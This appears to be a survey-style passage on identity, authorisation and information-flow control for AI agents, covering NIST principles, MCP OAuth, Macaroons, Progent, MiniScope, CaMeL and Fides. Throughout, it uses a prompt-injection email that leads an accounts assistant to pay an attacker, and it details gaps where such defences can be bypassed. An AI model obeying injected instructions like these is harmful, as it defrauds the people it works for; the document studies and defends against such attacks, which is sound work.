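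The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese trade report, describes an August 2026 post in which NIST warned against this. When an agent uses a person's credentials, it is hard to tell who carried out an action, which can create legal problems for financial transactions and medical records. NIST raised the same concern about agents that run on an employee's computer with all of the employee's permissions.

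Bucci and colleagues compare shared credentials to a nightclub that admits each member by a secret code. A member who gives the code to a friend can't shut the friend out later without changing the code, and the club can't tell which of them came in. Giving the friend a separate code would solve both problems. Similarly, giving an agent its own identity makes it possible to trace its actions and revoke its access without changing anyone else's credentials.

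One objection to giving agents permanent accounts is the number of accounts to manage. An employee usually needs one login but may start dozens of agents in a day. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. Not every tool needs an account, but many need some credential that someone has to issue, review and remember to cancel. Permanent accounts also tend to collect permissions. Bucci and colleagues describe a user who grants an agent's requests one at a time, tires of the interruptions and gives it broad access. An agent shared by a department may end up with every permission that anyone there needs, so an attacker who takes it over gains more access than any one employee's login would give.

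Bucci and colleagues also doubt that an agent's identity is very useful. They argue that identity matters mainly for finding a responsible party, and a program that exists for seconds can't be one. They compare an agent's identity to a car's serial number, which is of little interest to a driver injured by that car. An attacker can always start another agent with a new identity. They add that agents need secrets to prove who they are, and that a clever prompt may get an agent to reveal them.

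A practical answer to the objection about secrets is to keep them where the model can't read them. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe a platform they built that gives each agent a certificate when it starts and deletes that identity when it stops, by default after five idle minutes. The passwords and keys for the agent's tools stay in separate containers from the process that runs the model. The platform shows that short-lived identities are practical, but the paper reports no attack on it, so their claim that even a compromised model can't leak credentials is untested.

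A delegation token helps assign responsibility because it records both the clerk and the assistant, so an investigator can trace the program's actions to a person. The growth in accounts is a harder problem. Temporary identities leave fewer forgotten accounts, but the software that creates them is highly privileged, which makes it a target for attackers. An agent should probably have its own identity and very little permanent authority. For example, the assistant could get its payment authority from the clerk's session each morning and lose it when the work is done.

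### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. It uses OAuth, as set out in the latest revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026). Authorisation remains optional, so a tool can comply with the protocol without it. Tools that the agent reaches over the web should follow the specification if they support authorisation, while tools that communicate directly with a program on the same machine should take their credentials from its environment.

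The strictest rules limit where a token can be used. When a client, the software that runs the agent, requests a token, it must name the tool server the token is for. A server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. If the company ran its mailbox and payment tools as MCP servers, a thief couldn't use a stolen mailbox token to make payments. A server also must not forward the client's token to another service, so the payment tool needs a separate token to contact the bank.

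An agent's permissions can grow during a task. When its token lacks a needed scope, the server should refuse the request and name the missing permission, and the client can then request a new token. The client requests the earlier scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. By the end of a long task, the agent can therefore have far more authority than the last step requires.

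Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records the user's consent once, and an agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never pictured. A valid grant, she writes, "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." OAuth also identifies the client software but not which running agent is using it.

The section on confused deputies in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) covers a narrower problem than David C does. In the attack it describes, an attacker uses stolen authorisation codes to obtain tokens through an intermediary server without the user's consent. To prevent this, certain intermediaries must ask the user to approve each newly registered client. A company could follow the whole section and still pay the packaging supplier's invoice to an attacker.

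### What NIST proposes

NIST began its work on AI agent identity in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST published ten design principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for every agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record that it can't alter. The principles also distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try.

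This last principle bears most directly on the hostile email. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions together. That fits the case of the accounts assistant, where delegation alone would have recorded the fraud more accurately without stopping it. The principles are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide.

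@IT lists Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for detailed permissions, among the standards that NIST considers relevant. It could repair the kind of loss that Zhou and Zhang describe, because a token could permit a payment of £8,400 to one named account instead of payments in general. But if the assistant fills in the account number after reading the email, the authorisation server may issue a precise, valid token for paying the attacker. The number has to come from the supplier's record or from a person who has checked it.

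### What identity does achieve

With a delegation token, the company can quickly establish that the assistant made the £8,400 payment while working for a particular clerk. Investigators then know that the clerk didn't enter the payment by hand, and which agent's records to read. The token doesn't identify the attacker, who never had an account on the company's systems. For that, the company also needs a log of what the assistant read before it paid. Such logs can also help before an attack succeeds. David C expects attackers to need several tries, and a series of failed tool calls by one agent may expose them.

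The company can then revoke the assistant's access and leave the clerk's alone. Depending on the design, the assistant may keep its access for a while, because under the token exchange standard, cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens issued from it. This hardly matters if the issued token expires in a minute, but one that lasts all day could allow many more payments. Revoking access also doesn't reverse a payment the assistant has already submitted, so the company would have to ask its bank to stop or return the money.

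Identity-based access control still limits the harm a misled assistant can do. The assistant has read-only access to supplier records, so no email can make it change the account on file. The £10,000 per-payment limit doesn't cap the total, because an attacker can split a payment, but a daily cap of £50,000 on the assistant's account would limit the day's loss to that amount. The payment system has to keep the running total, because an email might persuade the assistant that it hadn't paid anyone yet that day.

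## Which access-control models suit autonomous agents?

The payment system checks who is paying and how much, but not which account receives the money. A rule can stop the £8,400 payment only if it depends on the receiving account, and access-control models differ in what their rules usually refer to.

### One payment rule in four models

Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles and gives roles to users. The company's present arrangement amounts to this rule:

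`the role payments-assistant may submit payments of up to £10,000`

The attacker's payment passes, because the assistant has the role and the amount is below the limit.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) evaluates properties of the requester, the object, the action and the surroundings. The company could write:

`permit a payment if the requester is a payments agent, the amount is at most £10,000, and the account number equals the one on file for the supplier`

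This stops the attacker's payment. But if the rule checked only the attributes for time of day, device and department, it would allow the payment, because the assistant would be paying from its usual server on an ordinary morning.

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) decides by how people and things are connected. Someone may open a file, for example, because they belong to the team that owns the folder. The payment rule would be:

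`permit payment of an invoice to an account if the account belongs to the supplier that issued the invoice`

The company's records contain no such link for the attacker's account, so the payment fails. The assistant must not be able to add links itself, or instructions in an email could cause it to add one.

Under capability-based access control, a requester presents a reference that identifies an object and carries the permission to use it, as in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. The assistant would hold:

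`pay(packaging supplier, up to £10,000)`

The payment system looks up the account itself, so the assistant has nowhere to enter the attacker's.

Role-based access control could also stop the payment if the company replaced the operation "submit a payment" with "pay a supplier at the account on file" and gave the role only that operation. The choice of access-control model matters less than whether the rule depends on the supplier's record. Anyone who gets that record changed can therefore bypass all of these rules.

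### Jobs and tasks

Role-based access control suits people whose jobs change little from month to month. An administrator decides what access an accounts clerk needs and seldom has to revisit the decision. An agent may pay invoices and then chase a missing delivery an hour later, and a role broad enough for both tasks gives it more access than either requires.

Cisco, a vendor that promotes its own identity framework for agents, gives the example of an agent that has to order a laptop for a new employee. If the agent uses the employee's permissions, it can't see the budget or reach the purchasing tools. If it uses the finance manager's role, it can order the laptop, but it can also read confidential forecasts, payroll data and vendor contracts. Cisco proposes to authorise each task, tool and transaction instead of giving the agent a person's permissions, and to end the authorisation when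 the task ends. For the accounts assistant, these might be *pay today's invoices*, *the payment tool* and *£8,400 to the packaging supplier's account on file*.

The laptop example slightly understates what roles can do, because the company could create a role that only permits ordering laptops. But it would then have to define and review a new role for every kind of task. Cisco also objects that attribute rules become too complicated for auditors and that relationship graphs change too slowly for agents. But it reports no test of its own model, and rules for individual transactions could become just as hard to audit. Cisco also promises that every step will be reversible, which seems doubtful for a bank payment.

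Cisco presents its model as a layer on top of roles, which is also the usual reply to the objection. The role sets an outer limit, and narrower rules apply within it for each task. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines such a design, with role-based ceilings, a classifier that reads the task's context, and prohibitions on certain combinations of permissions. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) still relies on least-privilege roles. An outer limit is valuable because it holds even when the narrower rules are wrong. For example, if the assistant's role excludes payroll, it can't gain payroll access because the system misjudged its current task.

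Roles also support separation of duty, which prevents anyone from holding two permissions that are dangerous together, such as editing supplier records and paying suppliers. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what agents can do by influencing each other. For example, if a separate agent maintains the supplier records, an attacker could send an email that persuades it to change the packaging supplier's account number. The accounts assistant would then pay the attacker without breaking the rule on accounts.

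### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Agent frameworks often use "capability" loosely, to mean a tool that the agent has. In the strict sense, a capability gives access to a particular object, and its holder can pass on a weaker version of it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common frameworks, which controlled the tools an agent held but did not by default authorise each call. An assistant with a payment tool could therefore make any payment the tool accepted.

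Macaroons are tokens that let a holder do this without going back to the issuer. They rely on a message authentication code (MAC), a function that combines a key and some text into a short signature. Computing the signature is easy with the key, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the signature to the key. The process goes like this:

1. The payment system creates a token and signs its identifier with a secret key *k*, which gives *s*₀ = MAC(*k*, identifier).
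2. The program that runs the assistant adds a condition, called a caveat, such as *supplier = packaging*. It uses the old signature as the key for a new one, *s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, caveat 1), and passes on the token with *s*₁ in place of *s*₀.
3. The next holder adds *amount ≤ £8,400* in the same way, which gives *s*₂ = MAC(*s*₁, caveat 2).
4. When the token comes back with a payment request, the payment system uses *k* to recompute the whole chain. If the result equals *s*₂, it checks that the payment meets every caveat.

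Anyone who has *s*₂ can add a third caveat. Removing the second would require *s*₁, which the holder can't calculate from *s*₂. Each agent that passes the token on can therefore restrict its authority but not expand it.

This protects the company only if the caveats are right and the agent doesn't also have the original token. Zhou and Zhang's CAPMAS selects a sub-agent's permissions by how well their meaning fits the task, then uses Macaroons to prevent anyone from widening them. If the selection is too broad, the Macaroons don't correct it.

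*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a prototype for coding agents that sets a ceiling on the agent's authority for the whole task. It does this before the agent reads any project files or tool output, so hostile text in the project cannot raise the ceiling. When the agent later hands work to a sub-agent, it requests a grant for that subtask, which must fall within the ceiling.

### Choosing the wrong capability

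Suppose the assistant holds capabilities to pay two suppliers, the packaging company and a haulage firm. The haulage firm dishonestly emails to say that it has bought the £8,400 debt owed to the packaging company and that the money is now payable to it. The assistant believes this and pays the haulage firm. The capability is genuine, and the money goes to the haulage firm's account on file.

A capability allows its holder to pay the haulier, but doesn't show that the company owes the haulier anything. The assistant's model chooses which capability to use by interpreting its context, which includes the haulier's email. The company could take this choice away from the model, and so prevent the mistake, by having a separate program match each invoice to a purchase order and release only the capability to pay that supplier that amount.

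*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes authorising only the specific action a user's task implies, such as "transfer $100 to Bob", whereas OAuth grants a whole operation, such as "transfer". This approach suits requests that include the recipient and the amount. If a clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoices that are due, both details have to come from the company's records.

### Progent checks every tool call

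Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checking program between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the contents of the call, and allows or forbids it. A rule for the packaging invoice might be:

`allow submit_payment when supplier = "packaging" and account = "(number on file)" and amount ≤ 8400`

Progent checks each call against its rules without using a model. Forbid rules take priority over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it then returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

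A model writes the rules, however. It drafts a policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

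Progent has to prevent hostile text from changing the policy itself. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, tests the condition. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow permissions. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one.

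Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. To simulate a careless user, they approved every policy expansion automatically. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so few needed review. Progent also cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks on its own, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

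These results are better than those of most filters, but the tests favour this kind of defence. Many benchmark attacks need a tool or recipient that the task doesn't, so least privilege blocks them. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, considering them unrealistic and outside Progent's scope. Their adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate only slightly, but with two fixed wordings and one automated method, they tested Progent much less thoroughly than Nasr and colleagues tested their 12 defences.

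The narrowing rule can fail to protect the accounts assistant. The clerk's request contains no account numbers, so the initial policy might allow payments of up to £10,000 to any account. The assistant then reads the hostile email, and the model that writes the policy proposes to allow payment only to the attacker's account. Because this permits fewer payments than before, it counts as a narrowing, and Progent applies it without approval. If the initial policy had allowed no payments, the same proposal would have been an expansion and would have needed approval. The human-review test assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted use of a tool such as `send_money`, a safeguard that works only for companies with equally careful reviewers.

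### MiniScope chooses permissions for a plan

A person or a model has to write Progent's rules. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by using permissions that services already define. Gmail, Slack and similar services group their operations into OAuth scopes, and public documentation lists the operations each scope permits. If every operation in one scope also appears in another, MiniScope treats the second as broader. Scope names can mislead. In Google Calendar, for example, the scopes for reading only public events or only one's own events permit more operations than the general scope for reading events.

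The agent submits a plan that lists its intended tool calls. MiniScope then solves this problem:

*minimise* Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, *with every call in the plan covered by at least one selected scope*

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) is the number of operations that *v* permits. Suppose the assistant needs to look up a supplier and list its unpaid invoices:

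| Scope | Operations permitted | Covers the lookup | Covers the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 3 | Yes | No |
| Invoices | 3 | No | Yes |
| Payables | 4 | Yes | Yes |

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would select Suppliers and Invoices, with a total weight of 6. MiniScope selects Payables, which has a lower weight of 4. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

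If the plan needs a new scope, MiniScope prompts the user to allow it once, for the session or always, or to refuse. It attaches the user's real credentials only to calls within the granted scopes. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. Deleting mail requires full mailbox access, so the user receives an unexpected request for that access and can refuse.

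Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications with 32 to 247 operations each. They found few public records of what people ask agents to do, so they had a model generate requests ranging from single operations to tasks across several applications. Commercial language models that chose the permissions themselves reached 70–83% optimality, and open models reached 20–34%. Because MiniScope's solver finds the minimum by design, these figures measure how often a model agrees with MiniScope's definition of least privilege and are only weak evidence of how many attacks either would stop. The solver added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on their habits.

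Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, because a scope that can only move money scores lower than one that can read ten kinds of calendar entry. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set of scopes is unique. Two sets could tie for the lowest score even though one lets the agent read mail and the other lets it send mail.

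MiniScope also does not protect against a call that stays within a granted scope but has different contents, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The hostile payment is such a call. Progent can restrict the account number if somebody has written the right rule.

### The plan comes before least privilege

MiniScope minimises the permissions for whatever plan the agent submits, but the plan itself may be needlessly intrusive. Suppose the clerk asks how much the company owes the packaging supplier. The assistant could look up the supplier's open invoices, or it could get the same answer by exporting the company's entire ledger to an outside analysis service. The export plan needs access to the whole ledger and permission to send it out, so even an exact optimiser would request both.

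Zhou and Zhang therefore apply the limit when the agent chooses its plan:

*choose* π ∈ Π_q(*g*) *such that* *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Π_q(*g*) is the set of plans that achieve goal *g* to at least quality *q*. *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and *G* is the set the agent has been granted. For the clerk's question:

- *G* = {read open invoices, read supplier records, reply to the clerk}
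- *A*(lookup) = {read open invoices, reply to the clerk}
- *A*(export) = {read the whole ledger, send data to an outside service, reply to the clerk}

Only the lookup plan satisfies the condition. If no good plan did, the agent could ask for a specific extra permission, offer a more limited answer or ask the clerk to clarify. An agent sometimes needs to explore before it knows which plans are possible, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first. They also note that some plans can't be clearly ranked. For example, one plan may read sensitive files locally while another sends harmless files to an outside company, and company policy determines which is preferable.

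Agents left to choose their own tools often pick more powerful ones than they need. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. They argue that an agent can't limit the authority it uses if it doesn't know how much each option uses. In their example, a coding assistant has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can reach.

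Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with little authority and borrow more for short periods, within limits its owner sets. Each loan has a price that the agent can see, which is deducted from a budget that refills over time. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the budget, so an attacker who controls the agent can't overspend. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested this, and they leave open whether models would respond sensibly to the prices.

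Their design also includes absolute prohibitions, one of which forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world in a single session. The accounts assistant combines all three when it reads supplier mail, looks up bank details and pays. Sub-agents inherit these properties, so passing the payment to another agent in the same session wouldn't help. The company would have to redesign the job, perhaps by having a clerk start the payments separately.

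### Two buyers and one purchase

Narrowing a token doesn't enforce a limit that several agents share. Take the agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Its own token permits at most one purchase, so a token for at most one purchase is a valid delegation to Agent A, and an identical token is a valid delegation to Agent B. Each purchase also fits the grant when considered alone. The outcome depends on where the system keeps count:

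| Step | Separate limits | Common record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A has 1 purchase left | A reserves 1, leaving 0 |
| 2 | B has 1 purchase left | B's reservation fails |
| 3 | A buys | A buys |
| 4 | B buys | B stops |
| **Items bought** | **2** | **1** |

Checking and reserving have to be a single step, because otherwise both agents could read "1 left" before either reserves it. For any task limit *L*, the system has to maintain:

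*spent + reserved ≤ L*

A company can avoid needing a shared record by dividing the limit in advance. If two copies of the accounts assistant have a combined daily cap of £50,000, each could have £25,000. The total would then stay within the cap, but one copy might use up its share while the other had plenty left. This method doesn't work for a limit of one laptop, because that limit can't be divided.

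Timeouts complicate the count. If the shop doesn't answer Agent A, releasing the reservation could lead Agent A to buy a second laptop, and keeping it forever could leave the employee without one. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the unresolved request and asking the shop what happened. One system they describe, Bounded Agents, tracks budgets across a session, but its guarantee assumes that it admits actions one at a time. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on combined actions one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

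### Who writes the policy?

The hardest objection to detailed access rules is that someone has to write them. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a reviewer can check a phone app's permissions against its code, but an agent has no fixed program to check, and often nobody has said what it should do beyond the user's request. The policy can come from three places:

| Source | What the policy can reflect | Likely failure |
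|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Knowledge of the business and of past fraud | Rules that are too broad, missing or out of date |
| The user's request, before the agent reads anything else | What the user wants now | Rules as vague as the request |
| A model, while the agent works | Everything the agent has read | Rules that an attacker has influenced |

Administrators are good at writing rules for familiar dangers. Accounts staff know about fake changes of bank details, for example, and a rule to check for them by comparing account numbers takes one line. Administrators are worse at limiting permissions to what is needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct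 and complete policies, which people find hard to write.

An administrator can easily make a mistake in Progent, which lets a company write general rules that override the rules for individual tasks. If a general rule *allows* payments of up to £10,000, Progent accepts any such payment without checking the narrower rule for a particular invoice. A general rule that *forbids* payments above £10,000 avoids this problem because it leaves the narrower rule in force.

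Basing a policy on the user's request has the great advantage that no attacker has touched the request, assuming the user hasn't pasted in outside text. This approach worked well on AgentDojo, where many requests have clearly defined goals. A request like "Deal with the day's supplier mail" is much vaguer, so the resulting policy might let the agent do almost anything with suppliers, or too little. Follow-up requests are also difficult because the agent's context by then contains outside text. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the context before writing the new policy would be secure, but the agent would forget what it had learned.

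A model that revises the policy during the task can fill in what the request left out, but it also reads the attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism* warns that such updates may loosen the rules. Progent requires a person to approve every expansion of the policy. Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests, however, so human approval may not provide much protection.

The company can use all three sources if it restricts what each may decide. Administrators can write a few lasting prohibitions, and the clerk's request can narrow the assistant's permissions for the day. A model can propose further limits, but it shouldn't supply the account number for a payment, because it may take the number from the email. Progent's rules compare the contents of a call with fixed values and patterns, and can't look up a supplier's record. The company would have to build the lookup into the payment tool,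 or generate a list of approved accounts and update it whenever a supplier actually changes banks.

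## Can access rules follow data through an agent?

The accounts assistant may read supplier records, and it may send email. If an attacker gets it to email every supplier's bank details to a stranger, the read and the email can each pass their own checks. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. A per-call policy like Progent's could limit who receives the assistant's mail, but it would treat a thank-you note and a list of bank accounts alike, so the company needs a rule about the data.

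Information-flow control lets access rules follow data through an agent. It labels each piece of data, updates the labels as software copies and combines the data, and checks them before a tool call takes effect. The method dates from the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted it to agents.

### Two labels and how they combine

An *integrity* label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and is either trusted or untrusted. A *confidentiality* label lists who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine labels as follows when an agent mixes data *x* and *y*:

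- The result is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
- readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose accounts staff may read the records of both the packaging supplier and the haulage firm, but each supplier may read only its own. Only accounts staff may then read a table that contains both records. The assistant can therefore send each supplier its own record, but it can't send the table to anyone outside the company.

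Costa and colleagues use two basic checks. A consequential action, such as a payment, must be based on trusted data, and every recipient of a message must be permitted to read it. The second check limits what an injection can leak but doesn't stop the injection itself.

Mixing data can only make labels stricter, so a working system needs exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two. *Endorsement* lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose, as when a clerk phones a supplier and confirms its new account number. *Declassification* allows a specific release of sensitive data, such as sending the table to an auditor. Once the auditor has the table, the labels no longer control it. *Agent libOS* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own design.

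A person or a system has to decide on these exceptions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model receives the protected records and a proposed message, and classifies the message as safe only if it is unrelated to the records. The paper reports very little leakage, but this check reintroduces a probabilistic judgement into an otherwise deterministic control.

### The bank details, step by step

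Suppose the company labels the assistant's data and sets a policy for payments. The decision to pay and the account number must be trusted. The amount may come from an email, up to the £10,000 limit. The attacker's email then goes through these steps:

1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoices that are due. This request is trusted.
2. The mailbox tool returns the email. The sender's address is trusted because the mail server has authenticated it, and the body is untrusted.
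3. The program around the model stores the body outside the context and leaves a reference in its place. If the model read the body directly, everything it wrote afterwards would be untrusted, and it couldn't pay anyone for the rest of the session.
4. A separate model with no tools reads the body and extracts the amount and the new account number. Both are untrusted.
5. The assistant uses the sender's address to look up the supplier's record. The address and the record are trusted, so the account on file is too.
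6. If the assistant enters the account number from the email, the program refuses the payment. If it enters the account on file, the payment goes through.

Nothing in this process estimates whether the email looks fraudulent, so even a genuine change of banks needs a clerk's endorsement.

The source of the address matters in step 5. If the assistant had searched for a supplier named in the body of the email, the result would have been untrusted, because the attacker could have chosen which record the search returned.

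These labels wouldn't stop the haulage firm from falsely claiming the packaging supplier's debt, because the haulage firm's address is genuine and its account is on file. The company would still have to match payments to purchase orders.

### CaMeL writes the plan before it opens the mail

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted content. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how it works. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan written as code. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and returns values in a fixed format, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan line by line, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

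For the accounts assistant, the plan might be:

```
email    = read_next_email()
invoice  = extract(email.body, ["number", "amount"])
supplier = look_up_supplier(email.sender)
submit_payment(supplier, invoice.amount, supplier.account)
```

The email can't add a step, because the plan was complete before the assistant opened it. It can only influence the values that the quarantined model extracts. If the privileged model had also planned to take the account number from the email, the interpreter would have traced the number to the email and blocked the payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an injection alters a recipient's address.

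CaMeL stores each value's origin and permitted recipients in "capabilities", which are not the access tokens Hardy favoured. Each tool has its own policy for checking them. According to *SPA* (2026), these policies can express conditions that simple labels can't, but the guarantee then depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

Planning in advance means the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk* (2026) had to add this information to AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions, which lacked it. Adding it is a modest, one-time job. It is harder to handle an email that asks for something the plan didn't anticipate, such as a copy of last month's payment advice.

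### Fides lets the plan change

Microsoft's Fides, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, Fides stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model sees all other data directly. It can pass the variable to another tool unopened, or have an isolated model extract information from it. The model can also open the variable itself, but the context then takes on the stricter label and some tools become unavailable.

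Fides can also restrict the isolated model's answer to a few options. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice of three at most about 1.6. If the isolated model can only classify an email as an invoice, a question or a change of details, the attacker can cause a wrong classification but can't pass on new instructions. A company may decide that such a limited answer can safely influence a consequential action.

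Fides can therefore adapt its plan to what it finds, whereas CaMeL's code must cover the possibilities in advance. Fides also applies general rules to labels instead of using a separate policy for each tool.

### Security and task success

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one fixed style of attack. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real.

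The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't know in advance which fields its attackers will write to.

The price was in completed tasks. The table gives the percentage completed with no attacker present:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
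| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Fides completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four groups, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent and 42% for the ordinary agent with label checks. Hiding data in variables therefore recovered only part of the performance lost to the checks. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and raised Fides's success on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so Fides would probably lose less performance with a current one.

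Tallam and Miller quote the original CaMeL paper's completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. For CaMeL with GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues list a completion rate of 53.60%, with a margin of error of 9.9 points, and an attack success rate of 0%. These figures also come from published results, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that enabling CaMeL's policies halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, which always enforces its labels, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

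CaMeL did less well in a newer test. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attacks, of which 17.5% succeeded against an undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks, while the PromptArmor filter completed 90% and let through 7.5% of the attacks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a small sample, and CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single attack. Even so, a company might reasonably choose the filter for sorting mail and CaMeL for making payments.

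### Why a monitor must block harmless actions

The strictest standard for confidentiality is *noninterference*, which means that secrets have no effect on anything an outsider can observe. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible sets of company data that differ only in their secrets. Noninterference requires:

*observed*(*d*₁) = *observed*(*d*₂)

Noninterference compares two runs of a program, but a monitor observes only the one that happens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) covers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. It shows that they can enforce only rules that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. Whether a secret has influenced a message depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, so no such monitor can enforce noninterference exactly.

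An assistant might read a supplier's confidential credit rating and then email the supplier, "Thank you for your message." The email reveals nothing about the rating if the assistant sends this reply to every supplier, but it reveals that the rating is good if the assistant replies only to suppliers with good ratings. The monitor observes the same two steps either way, so to be safe it has to block the email in both cases.

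Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule. One example is a rule that forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file. This rule is easy to enforce, but the accounts assistant could not answer its mail once it had read a file.

Fides allows some leakage. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret. Fides instead guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that the agent copies into a message but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices.

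CaMeL tries to track choices too, but Garby and colleagues found a gap, based on an example known since the 1970s. In code, it looks roughly like this:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips `rich = False`. CaMeL would label `rich` as secret only if that assignment ran, so it treats `rich` as public and sends the email. If the balance is lower, no email goes out. The outsider can tell whether the balance is above the threshold by whether the email arrives, although no secret was copied into the message.

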